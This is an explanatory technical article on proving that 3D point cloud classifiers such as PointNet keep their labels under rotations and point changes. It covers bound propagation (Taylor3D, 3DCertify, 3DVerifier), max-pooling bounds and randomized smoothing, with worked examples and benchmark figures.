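# Certified robustness of 3D point cloud models to rotations and point manipulation

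## Point clouds, their classifiers and what a certificate promises

A point cloud is an unordered set of points in three-dimensional space. Each point has three coordinates and sometimes further measurements, such as colour or the intensity of a laser reflection. Point cloud models are neural networks that take such a set as input and name the object in it (classification), label every point (segmentation) or locate objects in a larger scene (detection). Cars and robots act on these outputs, so it matters whether a slight change to the input can make a model mistake a traffic cone for something else. Certified robustness is the study of proofs that rule out such errors. A certificate proves that the model's answer for one given cloud stays the same under every alteration in a stated set.

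Point clouds come mainly from LiDAR sensors and computer-aided design (CAD) models. A LiDAR sensor fires laser pulses, times each reflection and computes a point from the pulse's delay and direction. The cloud covers only the surfaces that face the sensor, and it thins out with distance. Most benchmark clouds come from CAD models, whose surfaces are meshes of flat faces. In *PointNet*, Qi, Su and colleagues (2016) sampled 1,024 points from each model's faces in proportion to face area, and scaled the object to fit in a sphere of radius 1. Many later papers do the same, so a shift of 0.01 usually means about 1% of the object's radius.

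Four datasets recur in what follows:

- ModelNet40: 12,311 CAD models of man-made objects in 40 classes, 2,468 of them for testing.
- ScanObjectNN: objects cut out of real scans, in 15 classes, with background points, noise and missing parts.
- ShapeNet-Part: 16,881 shapes in 16 categories, with a part label (chair leg, cup handle) on each point.
- KITTI: recordings from a car in traffic, including LiDAR scans of whole street scenes.

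### How PointNet turns a cloud into a label

A cloud of n points can reach a network in n! different orders, and the label should be the same for all of them. Ordinary networks cope badly with this. When Qi and colleagues fed the points to one as a plain list, it classified 24.2% of the ModelNet40 test objects correctly, and sorting the points first raised that only to 45.0%. PointNet removes the problem by its construction, which is short enough to write down:

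f(P) = γ( max over p in P of h(p) )

Here h is a small network that takes one point and returns 1,024 numbers, called features. Its layers have 64, 64, 64, 128 and 1,024 units, and it applies the same weights to every point. For a cloud of n points, the output is a table with n rows and 1,024 columns. Max pooling keeps only the largest entry in each column. This gives a vector of 1,024 numbers for any number of points, and reordering the points doesn't change it. The classification head γ, with layers of 512 and 256 units, converts that vector into one score per class, and the highest score gives the label.

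Suppose h returned only two features, and three points received (0.2, 0.9), (0.7, 0.1) and (0.5, 0.4). Max pooling gives (0.7, 0.9). The third point supplied neither maximum, so deleting it would not change the result. The points that supply a maximum form the critical point set, which a later section covers. When Qi and colleagues averaged each feature across the points instead of taking its maximum, accuracy fell from 87.1% to 83.8%.

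The full PointNet has an optional T-Net, a miniature PointNet meant to align the object before classification. It outputs a 3×3 matrix, and the main network multiplies every point by that matrix before applying h. A second T-Net does the same to the features halfway through h, with a 64×64 matrix and a penalty that keeps the matrix close to a rotation or reflection. Together they raised accuracy from 87.1% to 89.2%. The alignment is learned, however, and nothing forces the predicted matrix to cancel a rotation exactly, so a T-Net does not guarantee robustness to rotations. *Robustness Certification for Point Cloud Models* (Lorenz, Ruoss and colleagues, 2021) introduced 3DCertify, the first verifier for point cloud models, but left out the T-Nets because its kind of method cannot bound them efficiently.

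Two successors to PointNet, PointNet++ and DGCNN, appear in most experiments. PointNet++ groups neighbouring points and processes the groups in a hierarchy to capture local shape at several scales. DGCNN links each point to its nearest neighbours and recomputes these links at each layer as the features change.

### Rotations

A rotation matrix R is a 3×3 matrix with RᵀR = I, which preserves all distances, and determinant 1, which rules out mirror images. These matrices form the group SO(3), so two rotations in succession make another rotation, and every rotation has an inverse. Rotating a cloud means multiplying every point by the same R.

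Rotation by an angle θ about the vertical axis sends a point (x, y, z) to (x cos θ − y sin θ, x sin θ + y cos θ, z). This z-rotation has one parameter and is the usual case, because a chair on the floor may face any direction but rarely lies on its side. A general rotation needs three parameters, for instance one angle about each axis, with R as the product of the three single-axis matrices. Standard training randomly rotates objects about the vertical axis only, and each additional parameter multiplies the work for a method that searches or subdivides the angles.

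A function is invariant if rotating the cloud leaves its output unchanged, f(RP) = f(P), and equivariant if its output rotates with the cloud, g(RP) = R g(P). The cloud's centre of mass is equivariant, and the distances of the points from that centre are invariant. A class label should be invariant, and a detected car's heading should be equivariant.

### One attack by rotation, one by moving points

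Ordinary classifiers are not invariant. Zhao, Wu and colleagues (2020), in *On Isometry Robustness of Deep 3D Point Cloud Models under Adversarial Attacks*, divided the space of three rotation angles into boxes, sampled rotations from them and let the successes steer the search towards the boxes that fooled the network most often. With all angles allowed, a single try changed PointNet's answer on 92.7% of the ModelNet40 clouds that it had classified correctly, and ten tries on 98.3%. For DGCNN the figures were 79.6% and 97.3%. Zhao and colleagues then narrowed the range and ran a second attack as well, which starts from a rotation in the range and adjusts all nine entries of the matrix by gradient descent, so that the object also stretches or shears a little. On PointNet the two attacks succeeded as follows:

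| Range of angles, per axis | Rotation only | Rotation plus linear distortion |
|---|---|---|
| ±22.5° | 98.2% | 99.9% |
| ±11.25° | 69.5% | 99.8% |
| ±5.6° | 18.0% | 98.2% |
| ±2.81° | 5.5% | 95.5% |

The 95.5% in the last row is the success rate of transformations that distort the object as well as rotate it. Pure rotations within ±2.81° succeeded on only 5.5% of clouds. Lorenz and colleagues mistakenly cite the 95.5% as the success rate of 3D rotations in that range, and infer that no certificate for the same model could reach beyond such angles. Zhao and colleagues measure the distortion by the largest relative change in squared length, which averaged 0.287 in this row. A matrix with that value stretches the object by about 13% in some direction or shrinks it by about 16%.

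The pessimism is justified at larger angles. An attack limits what any method can certify, because a prediction can't be proved stable where a counterexample exists. The attack caused 98.2% of the correctly classified clouds to be misclassified using rotations within ±22.5° per axis, so no method could certify more than 1.8% of them against that range on that network.

Attacks on individual points can succeed by changing only a few of them. *Less Is More* (Tang, Hao and colleagues, 2025) looks for groups of points that do more damage when moved together than their separate effects would suggest. The attack takes the 256 points to which the classification loss is most sensitive, builds a cooperating group from these by checking the curvature of the loss, and then optimises the displacements. On ModelNet40 it succeeded on every cloud, moving about 34 of 1,024 points for PointNet, 62 for DGCNN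 and 52 for Point Transformer, a more recent architecture. Its success depends mostly on which points it moves. In the paper's comparison, random removal took out 413 points and fooled PointNet 53% of the time.

Defences without proofs can appear very effective against attacks like these. Jung, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *APC*, ran eleven attacks on PointNet, and its average accuracy fell to 6.0%. An older defence called IF-Defense, which reconstructs the object's surface before classification, raised it to 80.6%. Their own defence, a small network that adds a correction to every point, reached 84.7%, close to the 87.6% on unmodified clouds.

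A defense's average performance against known attacks is a poor guide to how it will handle a new one. *Transferable and Undefendable Point Cloud Attacks via Medial Axis Transform* (Tang, Gao and colleagues, 2025) shows this with an attack that is not among Jung's eleven. It distorts a skeleton of spheres inside the object and samples new surface points from the result. When IF-Defense protected PointNet on ShapeNet-Part, five earlier attacks succeeded between 0.6% and 17.6% of the time, while the new one succeeded 42% of the time. Each coordinate could move by up to 0.45, nearly half the radius of an object in the unit sphere, so the result is weak evidence about subtle attacks.

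### What a certificate is

Let f be a classifier, P a cloud and A(P) the set of altered clouds that the attacker may produce, the threat model. A certificate for P is a proof that

f(P′) = f(P) for every P′ in A(P).

Each proof covers only one point cloud. It shows that the label is stable, which is of little use if the label is wrong. A failed attempt at a proof does not show that the label is unstable, because the method may have been too coarse to find a proof.

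Some certificates are deterministic, meaning that they hold with certainty. Bound propagation, which passes guaranteed lower and upper limits through the network layer by layer, produces deterministic certificates. Others are probabilistic and have a small stated probability of being wrong. These are used when the classifier takes a vote over random copies or random parts of the input, because there are too many possible votes to compute them all. A cloud of 1,024 points contains more than 10³⁴ different sub-clouds of 16 points, so the certifier labels a few thousand of them and computes confidence limits for each class's true share of the votes. The guarantee applies to the vote as a whole, and the base classifier that produces the individual votes may still be fragile.

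For attacks on individual points the threat model is a count. Liu, Jia and Gong (2021), in *PointGuard*, define the perturbation size between two clouds as

η(P, P′) = max(|P|, |P′|) − |P ∩ P′|,

the larger point count minus the number of shared points. This is the least number of additions, deletions and modifications that turns one cloud into the other. Take P = {a, b, c, d, e}:

- Move a to a new place a′. Both clouds have five points and share four, so η = 5 − 4 = 1.
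- Delete a and b. The larger cloud has five points and they share three, so η = 2.
- Add a point g. The larger cloud has six points and they share five, so η = 1.
- Delete a and b and add g. The new cloud {c, d, e, g} shares three points with P, so η = 5 − 3 = 2. One deletion and the addition together count as a single modification.

η(P, P′) does not depend on how far points move, so a point that moves by a millimetre counts the same as one that moves by ten metres. The certified perturbation size of a cloud is the largest r for which a proof covers every P′ with η(P, P′) ≤ r.

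Certified accuracy is the share of all test clouds that the model classifies correctly and for which the proof succeeds at a given attack strength. Certified ratio is the share of correctly classified clouds for which the proof succeeds. Because it leaves out the clouds the model misclassifies, it makes the model look better when quoted alone. For one PointNet they trained for provability, Lorenz and colleagues report 77.6% accuracy and a certified ratio of 91.4% against shifts of up to 0.01 in every coordinate. The certified accuracy is therefore about 0.776 × 0.914, or 71%. This is an estimate because the ratio comes from a sample of 100 test objects.

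Certified accuracy is also a lower bound on a model's accuracy under the worst attack of a given size, while accuracy under any particular attack is an upper bound. Liu and colleagues compare 69.7% certified accuracy for their voting scheme with 0% accuracy for an undefended PointNet, both with 30 modified points per cloud. The 69.7% holds against every attack of that size, up to the stated error probability, while the 0% comes from one successful attack. The comparison is fair to PointNet because its accuracy under the worst attack can't be higher than its accuracy under this one.

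### Which certificate fits which threat

A proof against one threat rarely carries over to another. Rotate a cloud by a hundredth of a degree and every point off the axis moves, so the perturbation size is practically the whole cloud and a certificate for 30 points is void. A certificate for shifts of 0.01 does cover rotations, but only up to about 0.6°, because a point at distance 1 from the axis has by then moved by 0.01; at 60° it has moved by 1. In the other direction, an attacker who may put a point anywhere leaves bound propagation with limits too wide to prove much, and smoothing with random noise on each coordinate needs a cloud whose number of points stays fixed, so it has no answer to additions and deletions. Each threat has its own methods:

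| Threat | What the attacker may do | Certificates that can cover it |
|---|---|---|
| Rotation | Turn the whole object, within a range of angles or freely | Bound propagation (deterministic, limited range); randomized smoothing over angles (probabilistic); architectures that are invariant by construction (deterministic, all angles) |
| Small shifts of all points | Move every point by at most a fixed small amount | Bound propagation (deterministic); randomized smoothing with noise on the coordinates (probabilistic) |
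| Arbitrary changes to a few points | Add, delete or modify up to r points, over any distance | Votes over sub-clouds (probabilistic with random sub-clouds, deterministic if a fixed rule forms them) |

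## Proving rotation robustness by bounding a network's outputs

Bound propagation can prove that a classifier is robust to every rotation in a range of angles. Testing individual rotations can't, because the range contains infinitely many, and a classifier that is right at every whole degree may still fail in between. Bound propagation also works on an already trained PointNet without changing its weights. Lorenz and colleagues' verifier, 3DCertify, first encloses all the positions that each point can take during the rotation between two linear functions of the angle. It then passes these bounds through the network layer by layer to get guaranteed limits on the class scores. Finally, it checks that the correct class scores higher than every other class throughout the range.

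### Enclosing a rotating point

A z-rotation by θ moves the first coordinate of a point to x cos θ − y sin θ. Verifiers work with linear bounds, because a weighted sum of linear functions is again linear, and sines and cosines are not linear. Taylor's theorem supplies the missing straight line. For a twice differentiable function g and the midpoint t of the range of angles,

g(θ) = g(t) + g′(t)(θ − t) + ½ g″(ξ)(θ − t)²

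for some ξ between t and θ. The first two terms are a line. The last term is the exact error of that line, except that ξ is unknown. But ξ lies somewhere in the range of angles, so interval arithmetic can bound the error: replace every quantity by the interval of its possible values and work out the lowest and highest result. Adding these two constants to the line gives a lower and an upper bound for g. Lorenz and colleagues call the method Taylor3D.

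Their example is the point (1, 1, 1), rotated by an angle θ between −90° and 90°. The midpoint of this range is t = 0, and the first coordinate of the rotated point is g(θ) = cos θ − sin θ.

- The line: g(0) = 1 and g′(0) = −1, which gives 1 − θ, with θ in radians.
- The error: ½(−cos ξ + sin ξ)θ². In this range cos ξ lies in [0, 1] and sin ξ in [−1, 1], so the bracket lies in [−2, 1]. θ² lies in [0, π²/4].
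- The product: the error lies in [−π²/4, π²/8], or about [−2.47, 1.23].

So 1 − θ − 2.47 ≤ cos θ − sin θ ≤ 1 − θ + 1.23. The line 1 + θ approximates the second coordinate with the same error bounds, and the third coordinate stays at 1.

This enclosure is valid but too loose to be useful. The two lines are 3.70 apart, while interval arithmetic applied directly to cos θ − sin θ gives [−1, 2], which is only 3 wide. The true range is [−1, 1.41]. Lines give much tighter bounds over small ranges. For the same point and ±1°, they are about 0.00015 apart, while the plain interval [0.982, 1.017] is 0.035 wide, over 200 times as much. The gap between the lines shrinks roughly with the square of the angle, so halving the range cuts it to about a quarter but only halves the width of the interval.

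Lorenz and colleagues also adapted an image verifier, DeepG, to point clouds. Their version, DeepG3D, uses sampling and optimisation to look for the tightest possible pair of lines for each coordinate. For a z-rotation of 300,000 points, Taylor3D took 0.1 seconds on one processor thread, while DeepG3D took 1,502 seconds on sixteen. The two methods certified the same share of objects for rotations about one or two axes. DeepG3D certified more for a few combined transformations, such as the stronger of two twists followed by a rotation of up to 1°, where it certified 16.3% of objects and Taylor3D certified 7.6%.

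These times cover only the first of the three steps. In Lorenz and colleagues' measurements, a complete proof for a cloud of 64 points took about a minute, although they suggest that Taylor3D's speed would suit real-time applications.

The formula works for any twice differentiable transformation, and the chain rule extends it to combinations. A shear is linear in its parameters, so its second derivative is zero and the enclosure is exact. Even so, the share of certified objects fell from 93.5% to 70.7% when the shear parameter grew from 0.02 to 0.03, and this drop arises inside the network.

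### Passing the bounds through the layers

3DCertify passes its linear bounds to an existing verifier, DeepPoly. For every neuron, DeepPoly stores one linear lower bound and one linear upper bound in terms of the neurons before it. A layer of weighted sums needs no approximation, but the activation function ReLU, which outputs v if v is positive and 0 otherwise, needs one when v can have either sign. If v lies between −1 and 3, the upper bound is the line through (−1, 0) and (3, 3), which is 0.75v + 0.75, and the lower bound is v. At v = 0, the true output is 0 but the upper bound is 0.75, and thousands of neurons can each add a gap like this.

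The verifier turns linear bounds into numbers by substituting backwards. It replaces each neuron by its bound in terms of the preceding layer and repeats this layer by layer until only the angle θ remains. It then evaluates the resulting bounds at the ends of the angle's range. Suppose two neurons compute 1 + θ and θ, with θ between −0.5 and 0.5, and a third computes their difference. Subtracting the first two neurons' intervals, [0.5, 1.5] and [−0.5, 0.5], gives [0, 2]. Substitution gives (1 + θ) − θ = 1, which is the exact answer.

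Interval bounds alone are loose because they bound each coordinate separately, which loses the fact that all points of a rotating chair turn by the same angle. A proof based on intervals must therefore also cover deformed chairs, in which one leg has turned left and another right, and a network may well misclassify some of those.

On ModelNet40, the proof succeeds if the lower bound on the correct class's lead over each of the 39 other classes is positive. If any of these bounds is negative, the proof fails, though the correct class may still lead for every allowed rotation, because accumulated slack can make the bound negative. Any verifier that accepts linear bounds can compute these lower bounds. When Lorenz and colleagues replaced DeepPoly with LiRPA, the share of objects certified against z-rotations of ±1° fell only from 97.8% to 95.7%.

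### Bounding the maximum over all points

The bounds loosen most at PointNet's max-pooling layer. This layer takes a maximum over one value per point, while image networks usually pool only a handful of values. Lorenz and colleagues plotted the average distance between lower and upper bounds after each layer and found that the bounds began to diverge sharply after the pooling.

Their two-variable example takes y = max(x₁, x₂), with x₁ in [−1, 0.25] and x₂ in [0, 1]. The lower bound is y ≥ x₂, which always holds. For the upper bound, DeepPoly uses the largest value either input can reach, so y ≤ 1. This bound is a constant, so it no longer depends on the angle, and backward substitution has no terms to cancel.

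3DCertify keeps the dependence. There are two cases: either x₁ is larger and y = x₁, or x₂ is larger and y = x₂. The verifier computes the convex hull of both cases, the smallest convex body that contains them. From above, two planes bound it:

- y ≤ 0.2 + 0.2x₁ + x₂, which can reach 1.25;
- y ≤ 0.25 + 0.75x₂, which can reach 1.

DeepPoly allows only one upper bound, so 3DCertify keeps the one with the lower maximum and obtains x₂ ≤ y ≤ 0.25 + 0.75x₂. The gap between the bounds is a quarter of its previous size for every value of x₂. If the verifier can prove that one input always exceeds the others, it skips these steps and sets y equal to that input.

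The time needed to compute a convex hull grows exponentially with the number of inputs, so handling 1,024 points at once is impractical. 3DCertify instead divides them into small groups, bounds the maximum of each group, and then bounds the maximum of those results. For sixteen values, it would bound two groups of eight and then the pair of results. Group size had little effect on precision. The certified ratio for 64-point clouds was 93.5% with groups of 4, 8 and 12, and the proof took 56, 76 and 119 seconds per cloud, respectively. Larger groups took more than three hours.

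The following certified ratios are for z-rotations of ±3°, proved in one go. Lorenz and colleagues trained a separate PointNet for each cloud size.

| Points per cloud | Constant upper bound (DeepPoly) | 3DCertify |
|---|---|---|
| 16 | 95.1% | 97.5% |
| 64 | 91.3% | 93.5% |
| 128 | 72.2% | 81.1% |
| 256 | 51.1% | 66.7% |
| 512 | 39.3% | 49.4% |
| 1,024 | 28.1% | 37.1% |

The better bound helps most at 256 points per cloud, where it raises the share of clouds certified by 15.6 percentage points. At the usual 1,024 points, the method still fails to certify 63% of clouds. Most of those predictions are probably robust but unproven, since the rotation attack by Zhao and colleagues succeeded on only 5.5% of clouds at similar angles, though on a different network.

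A later formula makes the convex hulls unnecessary. Xiao, Ma and colleagues (2024), in *Towards General Robustness Verification of MaxPool-based Convolutional Neural Networks*, use only the two inputs with the highest upper limits. Call them xᵢ, which lies in [lᵢ, uᵢ], and xⱼ, whose upper limit is uⱼ. No input other than xᵢ can exceed uⱼ, so y ≤ max(xᵢ, uⱼ). As a function of xᵢ, the right-hand side is flat at first and then rises, and the straight line between its two end points lies above it:

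y ≤ uⱼ + (uᵢ − uⱼ)/(uᵢ − lᵢ) · (xᵢ − lᵢ)

If lᵢ is at least uⱼ, then xᵢ is always the maximum, and y = xᵢ. In the example above, xᵢ is x₂ and uⱼ = 0.25, so the formula gives 0.25 + 0.75x₂, the same bound that 3DCertify finds in more steps. The formula works for any number of inputs without grouping them. On image datasets, Xiao and colleagues report certified shifts up to 40% larger than with 3DCertify's bound, and proofs up to five times faster.

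### Splitting the range of angles

Since the enclosure is tight only over small ranges, 3DCertify cuts a large range into pieces and verifies each one separately. It certifies the whole range only if it verifies every piece.

Lorenz and colleagues tested this on a PointNet without T-Nets, using 100 random objects from the ModelNet40 test set with 64 points per cloud. They split every angle into 2° pieces. The number of pieces in the table is calculated from that width, and the percentages are certified ratios.

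| Axes | Range per axis | Pieces | Intervals | Taylor3D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| z | ±20° | 20 | 70.7% | 96.7% |
| z | ±60° | 60 | 54.3% | 95.7% |
| z and x | ±5° | 25 | 6.5% | 89.1% |
| z and x | ±10° | 100 | 3.3% | 73.9% |
| all three | ±2° | 8 | 1.1% | 69.6% |
| all three | ±5° | 125 | 0.0% | 58.7% |

All of these percentages are whole multiples of 1/92, so the network evidently classified 92 of the 100 objects correctly. The 95.7% then stands for 88 objects, which makes the certified accuracy at ±60° about 88%, and the 58.7% stands for 54 objects. (The paper's running text gives the reach for two and three axes as ±5° and ±3°, less than its own table shows.)

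This is a strong result for z-rotations. Widening the range from ±20° to ±60° reduced the number of certified objects by only one, presumably because training had already rotated the objects to every angle about z. The wider range covers a third of the circle. Covering all of it would take 180 pieces, which nothing in the method rules out, but Lorenz and colleagues did not report that result. The comparison with intervals is fair because both methods used the same pieces. A more refined interval method with 15,625 subdivisions reached 80.4% at ±60° about z, but only 1.1% at ±5° about three axes.

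Certifying general rotations takes much more computation, because a range that needs m pieces for one angle needs m² for two and m³ for three. Extending ±60° to all three axes would take 60³ = 216,000 pieces. At 56 seconds per piece, the fastest time reported above, one object would take 140 days of computing, although many machines could share the work. Covering every possible orientation would take about 2.9 million pieces (180 × 180 × 90, because one of the three angles needs to cover only half a circle).

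Wider pieces would reduce the number of pieces needed, but the share of objects certified falls quickly as the pieces widen. Using a single piece for rotations about all three axes, Taylor3D certified 73.9% of objects at ±1° and 8.7% at ±1.5°. DeepG3D got the same two figures, so tighter linear bounds on the points' positions would not help, and the looseness must come from the network layers that process the points.

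Part of the remaining gap is probably real fragility. On the PointNet that Zhao and colleagues attacked, even a perfect verifier could have certified at most 82% of the correctly classified clouds against rotations within ±5.6° per axis. 3DCertify's 58.7% at ±5° comes from a different network with far fewer points, but it suggests that the proofs were fairly close to the best possible result for small general rotations. The main difficulty is certifying larger angles at all.

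### T-Nets: bounding a product of two unknowns

The T-Nets that 3DCertify leaves out are hard to bound because their alignment matrix depends on the input point cloud. In an ordinary layer the weights are fixed, so the output is linear in the input. With a T-Net, each aligned coordinate is a sum of three products of a point coordinate and a matrix entry, and both factors change with the cloud.

Mu, Ruan and colleagues (2022), in *3DVerifier*, close this gap with a bound that earlier work had developed for transformers, networks whose attention layers also multiply varying quantities. Let a lie in [lₐ, uₐ] and b in [l_b, u_b]. Then a − lₐ and b − l_b are both at least 0, and so is their product. Multiplying out and rearranging gives

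ab ≥ l_b·a + lₐ·b − lₐ·l_b.

In the same way, (a − lₐ)(u_b − b) ≥ 0 gives

ab ≤ u_b·a + lₐ·b − lₐ·u_b.

Both right-hand sides are linear in a and b, which is all that bound propagation requires. For a in [1, 3] and b in [0, 2], the bounds become b ≤ ab ≤ 2a + b − 2. At the centre, where a = 2 and b = 1, the true product is 2 and the bounds are 1 and 3. The largest error is the product of the two interval widths, here 2 × 2 = 4, so narrowing both intervals tenfold makes this error a hundred times smaller.

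The calculation takes constant time per product. To reduce the remaining computation, 3DVerifier rewrites the bounds of each product directly in terms of the original point coordinates. When it bounds later layers, it substitutes backwards only as far as the multiplication, then uses these rewritten bounds to reach the input without passing through the T-Net again.

Mu and colleagues tested it on ModelNet40 against small shifts of all points, not against rotations. For each of 100 objects they searched for the largest ε such that moving every coordinate by up to ε provably leaves the label alone. On PointNets without T-Nets, where 3DCertify can compete, the results for max pooling were:

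| Points | Layers | Certified ε, 3DVerifier | Certified ε, 3DCertify | Seconds per step, 3DVerifier | Seconds per step, 3DCertify |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 64 | 5 | 0.0137 | 0.0079 | 0.40 | 0.54 |
| 64 | 9 | 0.0051 | 0.0036 | 8.3 | 51.4 |
| 512 | 9 (10 objects only) | 0.0052 | 0.0030 | 58 | 487 |
| 1,024 | 5 | 0.0135 | 0.0085 | 14.4 | 21.0 |

Each step tries one value of ε, and the search takes up to ten steps. In the third row, 3DCertify stopped after a few objects, so Mu and colleagues compared the two tools on ten objects. Across all their comparisons, including those with average pooling, 3DVerifier's certified shifts are 29% to 73% larger and its proofs are 1.4 to 10 times faster. That is a solid gain, but the abstract's "orders-of-magnitude improvement" in speed is generous, since the largest speedup is one order of magnitude.

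The printed description of the max-pooling bound mistakenly states that the maximum is at most xₖ, the input with the highest upper limit. For example, if x₁ is in [0, 1] and x₂ is in [0, 0.9], the stated bound is x₁. But when x₁ = 0 and x₂ = 0.9, the maximum is 0.9, which exceeds the supposed upper bound of 0. The bound is correct if xₖ is replaced by its upper limit, the constant uₖ, which is probably what Mu and colleagues intended. Anyone relying on the tool should check which version the code uses.

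The results with a T-Net need more caution. For nine layers, 64 points and max pooling, the average certified ε is 0.541, about a hundred times the 0.0051 of the comparable network without a T-Net. In a cloud scaled to radius 1, an attacker could then move every point whose coordinates are all below 0.541 in magnitude onto the centre of the object. The average object's label is unlikely to survive that. The smallest successful attacks in the same experiment also grew, averaging 0.846 against 0.020 without the T-Net. A change in the scale of measurement would explain both increases better than a gain in robustness, but Mu and colleagues describe the results as comparable in quality and do not discuss the jump. The experiment does show that bounds can be computed through a T-Net in reasonable time, taking 128 seconds per step for nine layers and 1,024 points. The layer list for their largest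 network includes a T-Net at the input but not the second T-Net that the original PointNet applies to the features.

In principle, Taylor3D and 3DVerifier could be combined to certify a PointNet with a T-Net against rotations. Taylor3D's lines express every coordinate in terms of the angle, and 3DVerifier's bounds are linear in the coordinates, so the lines can be substituted into the bounds. Mu and colleagues report no such experiment.

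### Attention and neighbour graphs

Most point cloud networks since PointNet (2016) compare points with their neighbours or relate them to each other through attention. As of October 2026, no published verifier appears to pass bounds through such a network. *NNV3* (Tumlin, Sasaki and colleagues, 2026) lists what the latest version of a general-purpose verifier supports. The list includes max pooling, 3D convolutions and two kinds of graph layer, but neither attention nor any point cloud network. Work on geometric transformations has continued for images. *Verification of Geometric Robustness of Neural Networks via Piecewise Linear Approximation* (2024) replaces the single bounding line with several connected ones, and *Lipschitz Optimization for Formal Verification of Homographies* (2026) covers the distortions caused by a change of camera viewpoint.

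The obstacle depends on the architecture. In DGCNN, it is that the network recomputes the links between neighbours at every layer. A rotation does not change the links in the first layer, because it preserves all distances between points. Later layers use distances between features, which do change with the angle, and the verifier has only bounds on them. Where two candidates' bounds overlap, either might be the neighbour, so the proof has to cover every graph that could result. Verifiers for graph networks assume a fixed graph. *Reachability-Based Formal Verification of Graph Neural Networks with Node and Edge Features* (2026), which describes the graph component of NNV3, leaves changes to the graph's structure for future work.

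PointNet++ should be easier to bound because it groups points by their distances in space at every level, so a rotation leaves the groups intact. The rest of the network consists of ordinary layers with several rounds of max pooling. Each round would loosen the bounds further, and this kind of looseness already halves the certified ratio when the number of points rises from 128 to 1,024. Attention multiplies pairs of varying quantities, which the product bound above can handle, and then normalises the results. Attention between all pairs of 1,024 points involves over a million such products per layer, each adding its own error.

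Other kinds of guarantee are available for these networks. NNV3 has a probabilistic mode that works from samples and so accepts any architecture, but its guarantee covers inputs drawn at random from the range, not the worst case an attacker would choose. *Certified L2-Norm Robustness of 3D Point Cloud Recognition in the Frequency Domain* (2025) certifies DGCNN against small displacements, with slightly better results than for PointNet. Randomized smoothing can certify any of these networks against rotations, but the guarantee applies to a vote over the network's predictions on randomly perturbed copies of the input, not to the network itself.

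## Certifying rotations and small displacements by randomized smoothing

Randomized smoothing makes many randomly altered copies of the input, runs the base classifier on each one and returns the most frequent label. A small rotation of the input changes the distribution of these copies only slightly, so a label with a large lead remains the most frequent. The proof uses only each label's share of the predictions, so it works for DGCNN or an attention network as well as for PointNet, and it avoids the looseness that max pooling adds to propagated bounds on large clouds.

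### From vote shares to a certified angle

A base classifier h labels randomly rotated copies of a chair's point cloud P. Each copy is rotated about the z-axis by an angle ε, drawn from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation σ. Let p_A be the probability that h gives a copy the most likely label, A, and p_B the probability that it gives the second most likely, B. If an attacker first rotates the chair by α, each copy is rotated by α + ε in total, so the angles follow a normal distribution with mean α and standard deviation σ.

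How far can A's share fall? The certifier knows only that h answers A on some set of angles with probability p_A under the old curve. The Neyman-Pearson lemma, a result about statistical tests, identifies the worst such set: the angles whose probability shrinks most when the curve moves. For a normal curve moving to the right, these are all the angles below a threshold, σΦ⁻¹(p_A), where Φ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution and Φ⁻¹ its inverse. After the move, A's share is still at least

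Φ(Φ⁻¹(p_A) − α/σ).

By the same reasoning, B's share is at most Φ(Φ⁻¹(p_B) + α/σ). A stays ahead as long as the first number exceeds the second, which means

α < (σ/2)(Φ⁻¹(p_A) − Φ⁻¹(p_B)).

With σ = 20°, p_A = 0.95 and p_B = 0.05, the two inverse values are 1.645 and −1.645, and the certified angle is 10° × 3.29, or about 33°. In the worst case, A's share falls from 95% to 74% at 20° and reaches 50% at 33°. A base classifier that outputs "chair" below 33° and "table" above it would produce exactly these shares, so the vote shares alone aren't enough to certify a larger angle. This worst-case argument goes back to work by Cohen and colleagues in 2019, and according to *Position* (2025), it has performed better than derivations from differential privacy.

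The certifier has to estimate p_A by sampling. *TPC* (Chu, Li and Li, 2022) draws 1,000 rotations per object and computes a Clopper-Pearson lower limit at 99.9% confidence. This limit is the value of p_A at which the observed number of votes, or more, would have a probability of 0.1%. For 970 votes out of 1,000, it is about 0.95. *TPC* then sets p_B to 1 minus this limit, which is safe because no runner-up can have more than the remaining probability.

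The number of samples also limits the radius. If 1,000 votes are unanimous, we can conclude only that p_A is at least 0.993 (0.001^(1/1000)), which gives a radius of 2.46σ. With 10,000 unanimous votes, the radius is 3.2σ. Certifying ±180° with 1,000 votes therefore requires a σ of at least 73°, so the base classifier has to recognise the object at almost every angle.

### Why one axis is easier than three

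The derivation relied on the attacker's angle and the random angle adding up. Chu and colleagues sort transformations by whether such a step is possible:

- Additive: two transformations in succession equal one whose parameter is the sum. Examples are z-rotation, shearing along z, and twisting, which turns each point about the vertical axis by an angle proportional to its height.
- Composable: two in succession make another of the same kind, but the parameters combine in a more complicated way. General rotations belong here.
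- Indirectly composable: two in succession may make something of a different kind. Tapering multiplies x and y by 1 + θz, so tapering twice multiplies them by (1 + θ₁z)(1 + θ₂z). This product contains a z² term, which no single taper has.

General rotations are not additive, because the result of two rotations can depend on their order, while adding their parameters would give the same result in either order. For example, a 90° turn about the x-axis moves the point (0, 0, 1) to (0, −1, 0), and a 90° turn about the y-axis then leaves it there. If the turn about the y-axis comes first, the point moves to (1, 0, 0), and the turn about the x-axis leaves it there.

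In principle, the Neyman-Pearson argument still holds for composable transformations. The certifier would compare the distribution of random rotations before and after an attacker's rotation. But when the random rotations cluster around zero, Chu and colleagues found the distribution after the attacker's rotation too complicated to work with.

### A grid of rotations

To get around this, they instead smooth by adding independent, normally distributed noise to every coordinate of every point. Successive displacements add together, so the same formula applies, and the radius is now the total displacement up to which the vote's outcome is guaranteed to stay the same. This total is the ℓ2 norm, the square root of the sum of the squared distances that the points move.

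The certifier then lays a grid over all rotations up to an angle R and runs a separate vote at each grid rotation. An attacker's rotation usually falls between grid rotations. If θ′ is the angle that separates it from the nearest one, each point p lies at most θ′‖p‖ from its position at the grid rotation, and the whole cloud is displaced by at most θ′‖P‖, where ‖P‖ is the root of the summed squared distances of all points from the origin. The proof covers every rotation up to R if the certified radius at each grid rotation exceeds the largest such displacement. With M steps for the angle and proportionally many for the axis, Chu and colleagues bound that displacement by

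(π√2/4) · R‖P‖/M.

(The last formula in their appendix has π under the root, which makes the error about 1.8 times too small. The steps before it lead to the version given here.)

This takes a lot of computation because the norm of the cloud can be large. For points inside the unit sphere, ‖P‖ can reach √N, which is 8 for 64 points and 32 for 1,024. Suppose R is 10°, the norm is 8 and every grid rotation has a certified radius of 0.1. Then M must be 16, which takes about 50,000 grid rotations. Chu and colleagues use 10,000 noisy copies for each one, so a single object would need half a billion evaluations. Their code uses a slightly tighter bound that reduces this by about a third. They list an inference time of 9.56 milliseconds per object for rotations up to 15°, which can't include evaluating a grid of that size.

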